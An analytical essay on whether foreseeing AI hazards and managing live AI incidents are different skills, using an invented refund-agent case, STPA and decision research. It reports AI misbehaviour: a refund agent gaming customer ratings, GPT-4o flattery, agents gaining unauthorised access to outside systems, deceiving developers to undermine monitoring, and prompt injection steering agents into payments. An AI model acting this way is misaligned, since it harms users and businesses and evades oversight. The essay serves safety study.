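# Foreseeing AI hazards and managing live AI incidents: are they different skills?

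## What are the two kinds of judgement, and how could they be shown to differ?

Companies and governments that deal with the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on two kinds of judgement. Hazard foresight is judging that a category of danger exists and matters before it has caused serious harm, as when a researcher argues that AI models will learn to cheat on their training tests. Incident judgement is judging what is happening in a live event, where it is heading and what to do next. An engineer needs it when an alert comes in and they have to decide whether to switch a system off.

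An organisation that fills its emergency team with its most far-sighted researchers assumes that people who are good at foreseeing hazards will also be good at managing incidents, while one that keeps its researchers away from emergencies assumes the opposite. Both may be wrong about why people perform badly, since capable people also fail when nobody tells them what they need to know or lets them act on it.

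### Hazards, incidents and near misses

A hazard is something that could cause harm, whether or not it already has. A hazard category is a group of hazards that share a mechanism. One example is models gaming the score their developers train them on, which can happen in a coding assistant as easily as in a shop's chatbot. An incident is a particular event in which harm or a serious loss of control is happening or has happened. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not.

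*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the vocabulary of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In that vocabulary, an AI incident involves actual harm, while an AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Near misses count as hazards. That grouping is awkward for a question about skill, because a near miss is an event that somebody may have to judge while it happens, whereas other hazards can exist for years without any event.

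Legal definitions of an incident also differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds no agreement on whether unrealised harm counts. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already occurred. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

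The definition of an incident should include loss of control, because responders cannot wait for harm to occur. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting AI security incidents, cites recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Responders to such an event have to make decisions before the damage has been assessed.

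Where the lines fall also determines what evidence survives. Aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and international banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) recounts. AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A danger that someone foresaw and quietly fixed may therefore leave no public trace, and an incident that a good responder stopped within ten minutes may leave little. Databases of AI incidents contain few examples of either kind of success.

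### How the tasks differ

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, separates the continuing exchange of knowledge about future risks from the real-time work of containing an incident. Its concern is with channels and procedures, so it does not settle whether the same people could do well at both. But the working conditions do differ on almost every count:

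| | Hazard foresight | Incident judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Could this kind of failure happen, and would it matter? | What is happening, where is it heading, and what should we do next? |
| Time available | Weeks to years | Minutes to days, occasionally weeks |
| Data | Designs, test results, theory, comparisons with other systems; few events or none | Logs, alerts and complaints; plentiful, incomplete and changing |
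| How soon the judge learns the answer | Often years, sometimes never | Often hours or days, though the cause may stay in dispute |
| Cost of a false alarm | Wasted research, a delayed launch, a warner whom colleagues stop heeding | A needless shutdown, stranded users, less trust in the next alert |
| Product | A named hazard category, with an argument that it matters | A working diagnosis and a run of decisions |

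The difference in feedback probably matters most. A responder who blames the wrong component usually finds out when the repair fails. Someone who warns of a new danger may wait years to learn whether they were right, and if colleagues act on the warning and the harm never comes, nobody can tell whether it would have happened without the warning.

### A refund agent in March and September

In an invented case, an online shop plans to let an AI agent answer complaints and pay refunds of up to £200 without asking anyone. Customers will rate each conversation, and the shop will use the ratings to train later versions of the agent.

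In March, before the launch, an engineer reads the plan and asks what would stop the agent from learning to pay people the shop owes nothing, if training rewards good ratings and money is the most reliable way to earn them. She can describe the mechanism, and she knows that models elsewhere have gamed their scores. But she has no wrong refund to point to, and she cannot say when the trouble would start or how much it would cost. She writes a two-page memo proposing that staff check a sample of refunds against company policy every week. The shop launches in April, and nobody sets up the check.

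One Tuesday in September, the finance team notices that refunds are running at three times their usual level. People often catch such problems before a monitor does. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. The on-call responder, who must answer alerts at that hour, faces different questions from the engineer's. Is the figure real, or does a report count the same payments twice? Which customers are getting the money, and since when? Has somebody found a way to trick the agent, or is it going wrong by itself? Would switching off all refunds deny money to customers with valid claims? Whether somebody is tricking the agent affects whom the responder should call, and NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed a similar division between AI under attack and harm from misuse or malfunction.

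To find out, he needs the agent's activity logs, the system's documentation and details of the tools the agent can use. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep these for investigators.

The responder soon suspects an update the shop made on Monday night to the software the agent uses to look up customers' orders. If the lookup is failing, the agent may be giving refunds by default. The responder reverses the update, expecting refunds to fall, but by three o'clock they have not. A colleague then reads forty of the wrong refunds. In nearly all of them, the lookup worked and the order record showed that the shop owed nothing. Most of these customers had threatened a bad review. The rise in refunds was small at first and had begun eleven days before Monday's update, just after the shop installed a version of the agent trained on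 the summer's ratings. The colleague concludes that the agent has learned to give refunds to get good ratings.

That moment is reclassification, which means realising during an event that it belongs to a different category from the one first assumed. It changes most of what the responder ought to do. He should stop the agent from making payments, or restore the version from before the summer training. He should also find out whether the agent has been handing out vouchers for the same reason, and whether the shop trained any other agents on ratings.

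Something close to this seems to have happened. In early 2026, Suja Viswesan of IBM described a customer service agent that approved refunds against company policy, according to DigitalToday's summary of a CNBC story. Viswesan attributed the failure to unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions, not to a technical defect. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, another summary of the story, adds that the agent was seeking positive reviews. Both accounts are second-hand and neither identifies the company, so they show little more than that the invented case is plausible. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its GPT-4o model flatter users, is better documented. The company suspected several training changes, including a new use of user feedback, that had each looked beneficial on their own. Ezell and colleagues note that even OpenAI's own staff could say only that the combination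 "may have played a part".

Reclassification makes it hard to separate the two tasks cleanly. Responders do it during an incident, under time pressure and while money is being lost, yet it requires a category, which is what foresight produces. How hard it is depends a good deal on whether someone has already named the category. If the March memo had reached the responder, he would only have needed to recognise a description, but if nobody had written it, he would have had to work out in an afternoon what the engineer worked out in March without time pressure.

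Accumulating anomalies also don't seem to be enough to change a diagnosis. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) studied problem detection, the process by which people first become concerned that events are going wrong, using 52 incidents and further interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons. They gave expertise a central place in their account. In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) rejected an older theory that discrepancies accumulate until they cross a threshold. The theory did not fit the incidents they reviewed, partly because the cues were often subtle and depended on context. Changing a diagnosis goes beyond first becoming concerned, but the finding plausibly applies there too. The eleven-day gap is a clue only to someone who already suspects that the training is to blame.

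Forecasting skill, planning skill and authority are easily mistaken for these two kinds of judgement. Forecasting tournaments score people on questions such as how likely the shop is to lose more than £50,000 to wrong refunds by December. They partly reward calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. But somebody has to think of the question first, which is all the engineer did in March. Someone can write a plan that lists whom to phone and which switch cuts off payments, yet be bad at working out which fault is under way. The responder may be certain by four o'clock that the agent must stop paying refunds, but lack the decision rights, meaning the agreed authority to order that step. If the refunds continue until midnight because the only manager who can stop them is on a plane, the delay isn't a failure of anyone's judgement.

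### Three explanations

Suppose that the September response goes worse, and the responder never gets past the lookup bug. The shop pays out for another week. Why?

The skill explanation is that the two tasks draw on different abilities, so different people excel at them. Foresight might depend on patience with abstract argument, and incident work on a readiness to act on incomplete information and quickly abandon a theory. If so, people tested on both tasks should rank quite differently on each, and the difference should persist after practice. Even after a year on call, the engineer would still be worse at incident work than colleagues who could not have written her memo.

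According to the setting explanation, both tasks use the same ability, and people perform differently because the tasks differ in time, data and feedback. The responder missed the pattern because he had only an afternoon, partial logs and a career of alerts that nearly always turned out to be bugs. If he had had the weeks the engineer had in March, he would have found the hazard himself. This explanation predicts that the same people will perform best at both tasks after comparable practice, and that the gap will narrow in slow incidents, which leave more time to think.

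The organisation explanation attributes failures to who hears about a danger, who may decide and what the organisation rewards. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, distinguish people at the "sharp end", such as pilots and surgeons, who deal directly with a hazardous process, from managers, regulators and designers at the "blunt end", who set the constraints and resources under which the others act. If failures start at the blunt end, the files should show that someone had the answer but could not get it to the person who needed it. Sending the memo to the on-call desk, or letting the responder cut off payments himself, should then improve results with the same staff, though adding people may not. *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems* credits teams with a wider range of cues and expertise than any member has alone, but finds that they also have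 their own failings.

All three can be true at once. In the shop, the memo sat in a folder, the responder had learned from experience to expect bugs, and the colleague who read the forty refunds may still be better at this than he will ever be. It matters how much each contributes, because rebuilding a team takes far more effort than forwarding a memo.

### Which evidence counts for most

The best evidence would come from measuring the same people on both tasks after comparable practice. Even then, unreliable tests could hide a real correlation. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means that a test has no random error. Foresight is hard to score because there are few outcomes to check predictions against, and they arrive late. If a foresight test had a reliability of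 0.4 and an incident exercise 0.8, a single ability behind both would produce a correlation of only about 0.57, which could be mistaken for evidence of two skills.

Everyday impressions from inside AI companies are also less reliable than they seem because of how people are hired. A firm that hires some people for outstanding foresight and others for outstanding calm in a crisis will have few employees with both. The two traits will therefore seem opposed among its staff, even if they are unrelated in everybody else.

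The next strongest evidence comes from studies of how experts in each task think, such as the work of Klein and colleagues. These studies can show that people responding to incidents and people foreseeing hazards pay attention to different things. However, they cannot rule out that one person could learn to do both, and they often rely on experts' memories. Cases in which one group did both tasks are weaker evidence still. They hold the people and much of the organisation constant, but there are few of them, and a group that foresaw well and responded badly may have had a harder task when responding.

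Official reviews come last, despite their access to documents and witnesses, because their writers know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group was not told which had occurred. Each of the other four groups read a final sentence presenting a different outcome as the truth, so three of those groups read a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred thought it more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

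They also judged the evidence differently. In one group of students, those who had read that the British won rated the relevance of British officers learning caution after sharp reverses at 5.78 out of 7, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they overestimated what they would have known without being told.

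Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success, from 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025, both in studies that also looked at depressive symptoms. These failures have to be weighed against a literature of more than 800 articles, which *Complexity in simulation-based education* describes as covering different ages, cultures and fields, including accident investigation. The failures cast more doubt on the size of the effect in any given setting than on its existence.

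*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own retrospective, warns of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". A reviewer of the refund affair would find the eleven-day gap glaring and the March memo prophetic, and would probably never read the other memos from that spring, which warned of problems that never happened. The most useful part of a review is its record of what people wrote at the time, and its verdicts on what they should have seen are the least useful.

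## How are new categories of AI danger recognised before they cause harm?

Disasters that look sudden often have a long history. The British sociologist Barry Turner built a theory on that observation in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, after studying official inquiries into accidents in Britain over an eleven-year period. In his account, an organisation starts with beliefs about what is dangerous and takes precautions based on them. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs build up, but people miss them or explain them away. Eventually something happens that nobody can explain away, and after the rescue work the organisation changes its beliefs. *Disaster Incubation*, an essay that returns to the theory, emphasises that Turner attributed disasters to an interaction of cognitive and social causes.

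*Barry Turner*, a scholarly review of Turner's work, recounts that his material included public inquiries into three major disasters. One was the 1966 disaster at Aberfan, a Welsh village where a tip of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses and killed 144 people. Residents had complained about the tips for years, and earlier tips in the area had slid. But the National Coal Board was focused on the dangers underground and had no policy on tips.

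If most disasters are like Aberfan, foresight largely means listening to people who already know something, which favours the organisation explanation. But Turner worked from inquiries, and governments don't hold inquiries into complaints that came to nothing. LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) asks what dangers come with reacting to every "weak signal" and every whistleblower, a question that inquiry reports alone can't answer. Some accidents also happen because engineers held a reasonable, well-tested belief that was wrong, and in those cases there may have been no warning sign to misread.

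### People who were right early

For their book *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy looked for people whose warnings decision-makers had failed to heed. They call these people Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. One was Ivor van Heerden, who became deputy director of Louisiana State University's hurricane centre in 1998. He modelled storm surges around New Orleans and concluded that the levees could not withstand a hurricane as powerful as Katrina, which struck in 2005. In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke also mentions a Boston accountant who warned about Bernard Madoff's investment fund and a Japanese seismologist who warned of a meltdown at Fukushima. These people were mostly specialists working on a problem in their own field.

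Clarke and Eddy turned their cases into a 24-factor checklist, the "Cassandra coefficient", which covers the person giving the warning, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, lists six of the factors, including an off-putting personality, a danger that has never happened before and decision-makers who lack the expertise to follow the data. These factors help to explain why people ignore a warning, but they are little help in judging whether it is true, since a crank can also be off-putting and predict something unprecedented. At an event covered by MIT News, Clarke described a more useful sign, which is that Cassandras give their data to other experts and invite them to prove it wrong.

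*Book review* (2018), a sceptical post on the blog Bayesian Investor, credits Clarke and Eddy with above-average skill at choosing which warnings to investigate, but doubts that they managed to explain how they did it. If so, the skill may be real but hard to teach from a checklist.

In the book's historical cases, the warning came true. A reader commenting under Clarke's article pointed out that he could set up a blog for every major city in the world and predict a severe slump in each. He would be right about a few, but that would not show he was good at forecasting.

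The second half of *Warnings* allows a fairer test, because it set out seven dangers that were still in the future in 2017: pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, asteroid impacts, AI, internet-connected devices and genetic modification. COVID-19 bore out the pandemic warning within three years. The others are harder to score. For example, James Hansen, the climate scientist behind the warning about rising seas, thinks sea levels could rise by several metres in as little as fifty years, and 2026 is too early to show that forecast wrong.

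### Hazard analysis by procedure

Engineers in aviation and other high-hazard industries look for hazards using procedures that make a team go through a system piece by piece, rather than relying on one person to foresee the danger. One such procedure, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats harm as the result of inadequate control, meaning that a person or program that should have kept some process within safe limits did not.

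*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to an AI agent that a company uses for its own research. The agent can run experiments, change files and browse the web, but the company doesn't know whether to trust it. A weaker but trusted model and a human auditor check its work. A "blue team" of developers maintains the safeguards and can shut the deployment down. The analysis has four steps.

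1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius listed six losses and followed one, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Here it was the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, so the agent must not send sensitive data to outsiders.
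2. They draw a map of who controls what, with the orders that each controller can give and the feedback that it gets. The blue team's orders include shutting down the deployment.
3. They take each order and ask how it could become unsafe in four ways: by its absence, by its presence, by its timing and by its duration. The blue team might fail to shut the agent down during a leak, or shut it down when nothing has leaked. It might act too late, or keep the agent off long after dealing with the problem. Mylius linked the late shutdown to 12 of the 18 hazards in the full list.
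4. They look for the causes of each unsafe order. For the late shutdown, an analyst might find that alerts go to somebody without the decision rights to act on them.

The method is useful here because an analyst can find a failure of incident response, such as the late shutdown, months before any incident. Mylius argues that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, and observes that the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. They estimated that doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is impressive for the effort, though the estimate is subject to hindsight bias.

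With STPA, someone still has to think of the danger. Mylius assumed that the company already had a threat model and took his list of hazards from it, so somebody had already imagined an agent that leaks its employer's secrets. In the invented shop, STPA would certainly have made the team ask what happens if the agent pays a refund that it shouldn't. Whether anyone would then have named training on customer ratings as a cause depends on who was on the team.

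### Four warnings about AI

Gaming reward signals is the oldest of the four AI hazard categories considered here. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Small demonstrations had appeared by the 1990s. When Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, bred simulated creatures for speed, they grew tall and fell over. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gave the warning its modern form. One of its examples was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so disables its own vision. Later that year OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, outscoring human players without finishing the race.

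Serious harm from reward gaming took much longer to appear, and the date depends on what counts as serious. In 2026 the danger is practical. The refund agent that IBM's Suja Viswesan described seems to be an example, and reward gaming also played a part in that year's OpenAI agent incident.

A model rewarded for human approval can game that reward by flattering people. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described this possibility in 2021, calling such models "sycophants". In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured it. They gave models a user's biography, asked for an opinion, and found that larger models were more likely to repeat the user's presumed view. This was a laboratory result based on multiple-choice questions, and nobody had been harmed. Just over two years later, OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o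 update because it was too sycophantic.

The problem has continued since that update. In *Chatbot psychosis*, an editorial in a British psychiatric journal, Kumari and Otermans (2026) write that general-purpose chatbots still prioritise users' engagement and satisfaction, and that developers have not trained them to encourage people to check their beliefs against reality.

The warning that chatbots could feed delusions came from outside the AI field. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, published it in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023. He has been candid that his evidence was thin. He had tried ChatGPT and other chatbots, and he told Aarhus University (*Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*) that his "gut feeling" was that they could be risky for people prone to delusions. He did propose a mechanism, however. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025),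 he argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing that it is a machine, could set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the machine confirms far-fetched ideas. There were no verified cases, so he made up examples, such as a user who believes that he has devised a plan to save the planet's climate.

Few people had read the warning, and few seem to have rejected it. Dolan reports that the editorial had about 100 views a month until May 2025 and more than 1,300 in June, after newspapers had begun to describe such cases. Clinicians did not always recognise the category when they saw a case. In 2025 a Danish man in his twenties arrived at a psychiatric emergency department with grandiose delusions and mentioned that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody followed this up. The connection emerged months after his discharge, when he read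 a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist.

By 2026 there was clinical evidence of AI psychosis. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a search of more than three years of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Three raters judged that 28 patients had experienced AI psychosis. For 60.7% of them it was a first psychotic episode, and in most cases the chatbot had amplified an existing problem. Most cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Flattery by the chatbot could explain that timing, but far more people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors had more reason to write the word "ChatGPT" in their notes. Kumari and Otermans call the phenomenon "no longer just a hypothesis" and add that nobody knows its scale.

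The danger of hidden instructions in text that a model reads was easier to demonstrate. The AI security company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it privately reported a basic version of the attack to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. That September, Riley Goodside showed publicly that a model might obey a command contained in a text it was supposed to translate. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the weakness "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by a team of security researchers, described the version that matters most for agents, in which the attacker puts the command in a web page or document that the model retrieves and doesn't need to talk to the model. The team demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat in February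 2023.

More than three years later, criminals are trying to make money from prompt injection. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for this purpose.

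The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which a database treats data as a command. The analogy helped programmers see the danger quickly, but it is a poor guide to the remedy. Database engineers solved their problem by separating data from commands, but a language model has no such division and only predicts the next piece of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, therefore considers it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

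| Category | Warning | Evidence at the time | Serious harm or criminal use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming of reward signals | June 2016, machine-learning researchers | Thought experiments, simulations | April 2025, if the GPT-4o update counts | About 9 years |
| Flattery | December 2022, machine-learning researchers | Laboratory measurements | April 2025 | 2 years 4 months |
| Feeding delusions | August 2023, a psychiatrist | Personal use, clinical knowledge | Several cases reported by mid-2025 | About 2 years |
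| Hidden instructions | February 2023, security researchers | Working demonstrations | Attempts reported in July 2026 | 3 years 5 months |

Chatbot-related delusions may have caused harm before Østergaard's editorial warned of them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* concerns a Belgian man who reportedly took his own life after a chatbot encouraged him to do so for the sake of the planet. It dates from March 2023, five months before the editorial. In Britain, prosecutors told a court in 2023 that a chatbot had encouraged a man who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. It is debatable whether either case belongs to this category, but if one does, Østergaard named a danger that had already hurt someone. Naming it was still very useful because it gave doctors a pattern to look for.

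Three of the four successes also share a mechanism, since flattery is a form of reward gaming and Østergaard himself now links the delusions to flattery. That leaves fewer independent successes than there seem to be. The people who foresaw these dangers had spent time with the systems and recognised something they knew from their own work, whether that was a badly chosen target, a patient who needs contradicting or a program that confuses data with commands. This looks more like expert knowledge applied to a new subject than a general talent for foresight, and it doesn't show how any of them would perform in a live incident.

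### Failed warnings and unforeseen dangers

Lists of AI warnings that came true omit those that didn't, such as OpenAI's warning about its text generator GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared malicious uses such as mass-produced fake news, but it released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Propagandists did adopt language models later, so OpenAI had identified a real category of danger even though it was wrong about GPT-2.

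The 2024 elections are a clearer example of an AI danger that seems to have been much smaller than predicted. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, which they expected AI to make worse, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. In December, Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in a low figure, however, and can count only what its fact-checkers catch.

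Harms that nobody foresaw are hard to find, because among thousands of papers somebody will have described almost anything. The best evidence comes from asking experts what they expect before they know the result. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code could make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. The finding came from a laboratory rather than an incident, but it shows that specialists can miss a whole category of danger in their own field.

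A warning can also identify a real danger but misjudge who is at risk. Østergaard's 2023 warning was about people prone to psychosis, but the Danish patient had no personal or family history of mental illness, and Kumari and Otermans mention anecdotal reports of others like him. A clinic that screened only the people Østergaard was worried about might have missed such patients.

### Why good foreseers are usually wrong

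Nobody has counted all the warnings about AI, so we don't know how often they are right. A hypothetical example shows how even someone with excellent judgement could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that researchers propose 200 new hazard categories, of which 10 are real. A judge reviews them all, catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. She correctly flags 8 hazards, misses 2 and raises 19 false alarms (10% of 190), so about 30% of her 27 alarms are right.

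Her colleagues see only the alarms, one at a time. If they come in random order, the chance that her first three are all false is about one in three (19/27 × 18/26 × 17/25). After three false alarms, many managers would have stopped reading her memos. Scoring her on overall accuracy would be even worse, because she is right about 179 of the 200 proposals (89.5%), while a colleague who dismisses every proposal without reading it is right about 190 (95%).

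Finding all ten real dangers would hardly help her reputation, because only 34% of her alarms would be right. Halving her false alarms would raise the share to 46%. If a second judge of equal ability reviewed her 27 alarms and their errors were independent, about 77% of the alarms both judges agreed on would be right, but the pair would miss between three and four of the ten real dangers. In practice their errors would not be independent, because people in a small field read the same papers and share the same assumptions.

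An office like the National Warning Office that Clarke and Eddy want in the White House would face this arithmetic every year. It would do better to consider the cost of acting on an alarm than whether the person raising it is usually right. When an alarm has a 30% chance of being right, a precaution that would fully prevent the harm is worth taking if it costs less than about 30% of what the harm would cost. The weekly sample of refunds that the shop's engineer proposed would easily have passed that test, but cancelling the launch might not have.

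Another problem with the judge's reputation is that people rarely settle whether a warning about AI was a false alarm. Most warnings give no date, so supporters can still call a warning early after ten years, even if critics counted it as a failure after one.

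## How do experienced responders judge an event that is still unfolding?

Emergency responders usually learn within hours whether a judgement was right, and over a long career they may get hundreds of such lessons. In the 1980s the US Army hired a company run by the psychologist Gary Klein to study how fire commanders use that experience. Textbooks of the time described decision-making as listing the options, scoring each against several criteria and picking the one with the highest score. Klein's team doubted that anyone could do this at a fire, and guessed that commanders compared only two options.

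### Deciding without comparing

The fire commanders mostly relied on recognising a type of situation they knew, and then usually knew at once what to do. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described difficult incidents from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over each incident to build a timeline, and asked about every point at which the officer could have done something else. They found 156 such decision points in 32 incidents. The officers had relied on recognition at 127 of them (81%) and compared options at fewer than 12%. Some officers had to be prodded to see that there had been any alternative, and the interviewers would suggest what a foolish novice might have tried.

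Klein and colleagues named this recognition-primed decision making. A commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and matches them to a familiar pattern. The pattern comes with a goal, a usual course of action and expectations about what will happen next. If the commander has some doubt and there is time, they imagine carrying out the action in this particular place. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) describes this step as a fast simulation, with no exhaustive list of pros and cons. If the imagined action works, the commander orders it. If not, they adjust it, consider the next action that comes to mind or reconsider what kind of situation they are in.

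One commander arrived at a highway overpass to find a semi-conscious woman hanging face down across the metal supports of a sign, with two of his crew holding on to her. He thought first of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to fit it and saw that this would endanger everyone, while fastening it from behind would strain her back. A rescue strap had the same drawbacks. Then he thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can be fastened from behind, and ordered one. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have been better.

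Recognition had given him something workable to try at every moment, but not the best option. The study doesn't show how often commanders choose well, because Klein and colleagues examined how the officers decided and did not score the results.

The officers may also have made their decisions sound better than they were. They were describing their own work from memory, 13 of the 32 incidents were more than a year old, and people can easily retell a long period of indecision as a sudden insight. The researchers also did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. Their main reply is that they designed the interviews to favor the opposite result, by asking first about rules and comparisons between options, and asking how else the decision had come about only when an officer could not describe any.

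Later work relied less on memory. In *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes studied commanders while they dealt with simulated fires, and other researchers have tested the model in the laboratory, including with chess players. Interviews have also revealed knowledge that flattery would not explain. Nurses in a newborn intensive care unit could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Going through particular cases with researchers brought out cues that were missing from the medical literature, and nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings. This evidence is fairly convincing about how experts decide, but it does not show how often they are wrong.

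### Seeing, understanding and projecting

Recognition only helps if the commander has the right picture of the situation. The engineer Mica Endsley calls that picture situation awareness and defines it at three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen in the near future. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) treats attention and working memory as the main limits on a person's situation awareness.

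The responder in the invented refund case did well on the first level, so another dashboard would not have helped him much. He went wrong on the second level when he blamed the software update, so he also wrongly projected that reversing it would bring refunds down. Such mistakes appear to be common. *Reducing Situation Awareness Errors in Air Traffic Control* notes that many errors occur when people have correctly perceived all the relevant information.

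Endsley's slide deck *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* lists poor situation awareness as a major cause of 88% of the accidents linked to human error in a review of major airlines between 1989 and 1992. Hindsight bias may have inflated that figure.

Projection starts from a live event and looks minutes or hours ahead, so it differs from hazard foresight even though the two sound similar. In March the shop's engineer had no event to project from, so she had to work out what kind of event could happen.

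### When to trust an expert's intuition

While Klein was admiring fire commanders, Daniel Kahneman, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was building a career on showing how often intuitive judgement fails. The two spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), adopt the economist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". They conclude that it deserves trust under two conditions:

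- The environment must have high validity, which means that there are stable relationships between cues a person could identify and what happens next. A building that is about to collapse probably gives signs of it. A share price that is about to fall probably doesn't, because traders would already have acted on them.
- The person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

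An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that their intuition is sound, because people can't tell from the inside whether an intuition comes from skill. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

On-call responders who deal with ordinary software faults meet both conditions reasonably well, because faults recur and leave traces in the logs, and responders soon see whether a repair worked. People who try to foresee new categories of AI danger meet neither condition. This difference is the strongest theoretical reason to expect experience to improve incident judgement more than hazard foresight.

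However, the argument applies only to intuition. The shop's engineer reasoned about refunds from a mechanism she could describe, not from a hunch, and she didn't have to do it in under a minute. Some foresight also gets quick feedback. A security researcher who suspects that a model will follow commands hidden in a web page can build the page and find out that afternoon. But the researcher can't practise judging how much harm the weakness will do over the next five years.

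Kahneman and Klein attribute most of the difference to the environment, which favours the setting explanation. But they also think "fractionated expertise", being expert at some parts of a job but not others, is the rule. Auditors, for instance, may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Ten years on call might therefore make someone an excellent responder without improving their foresight. To an employer, that would look like two separate talents, even though the difference would be learned.

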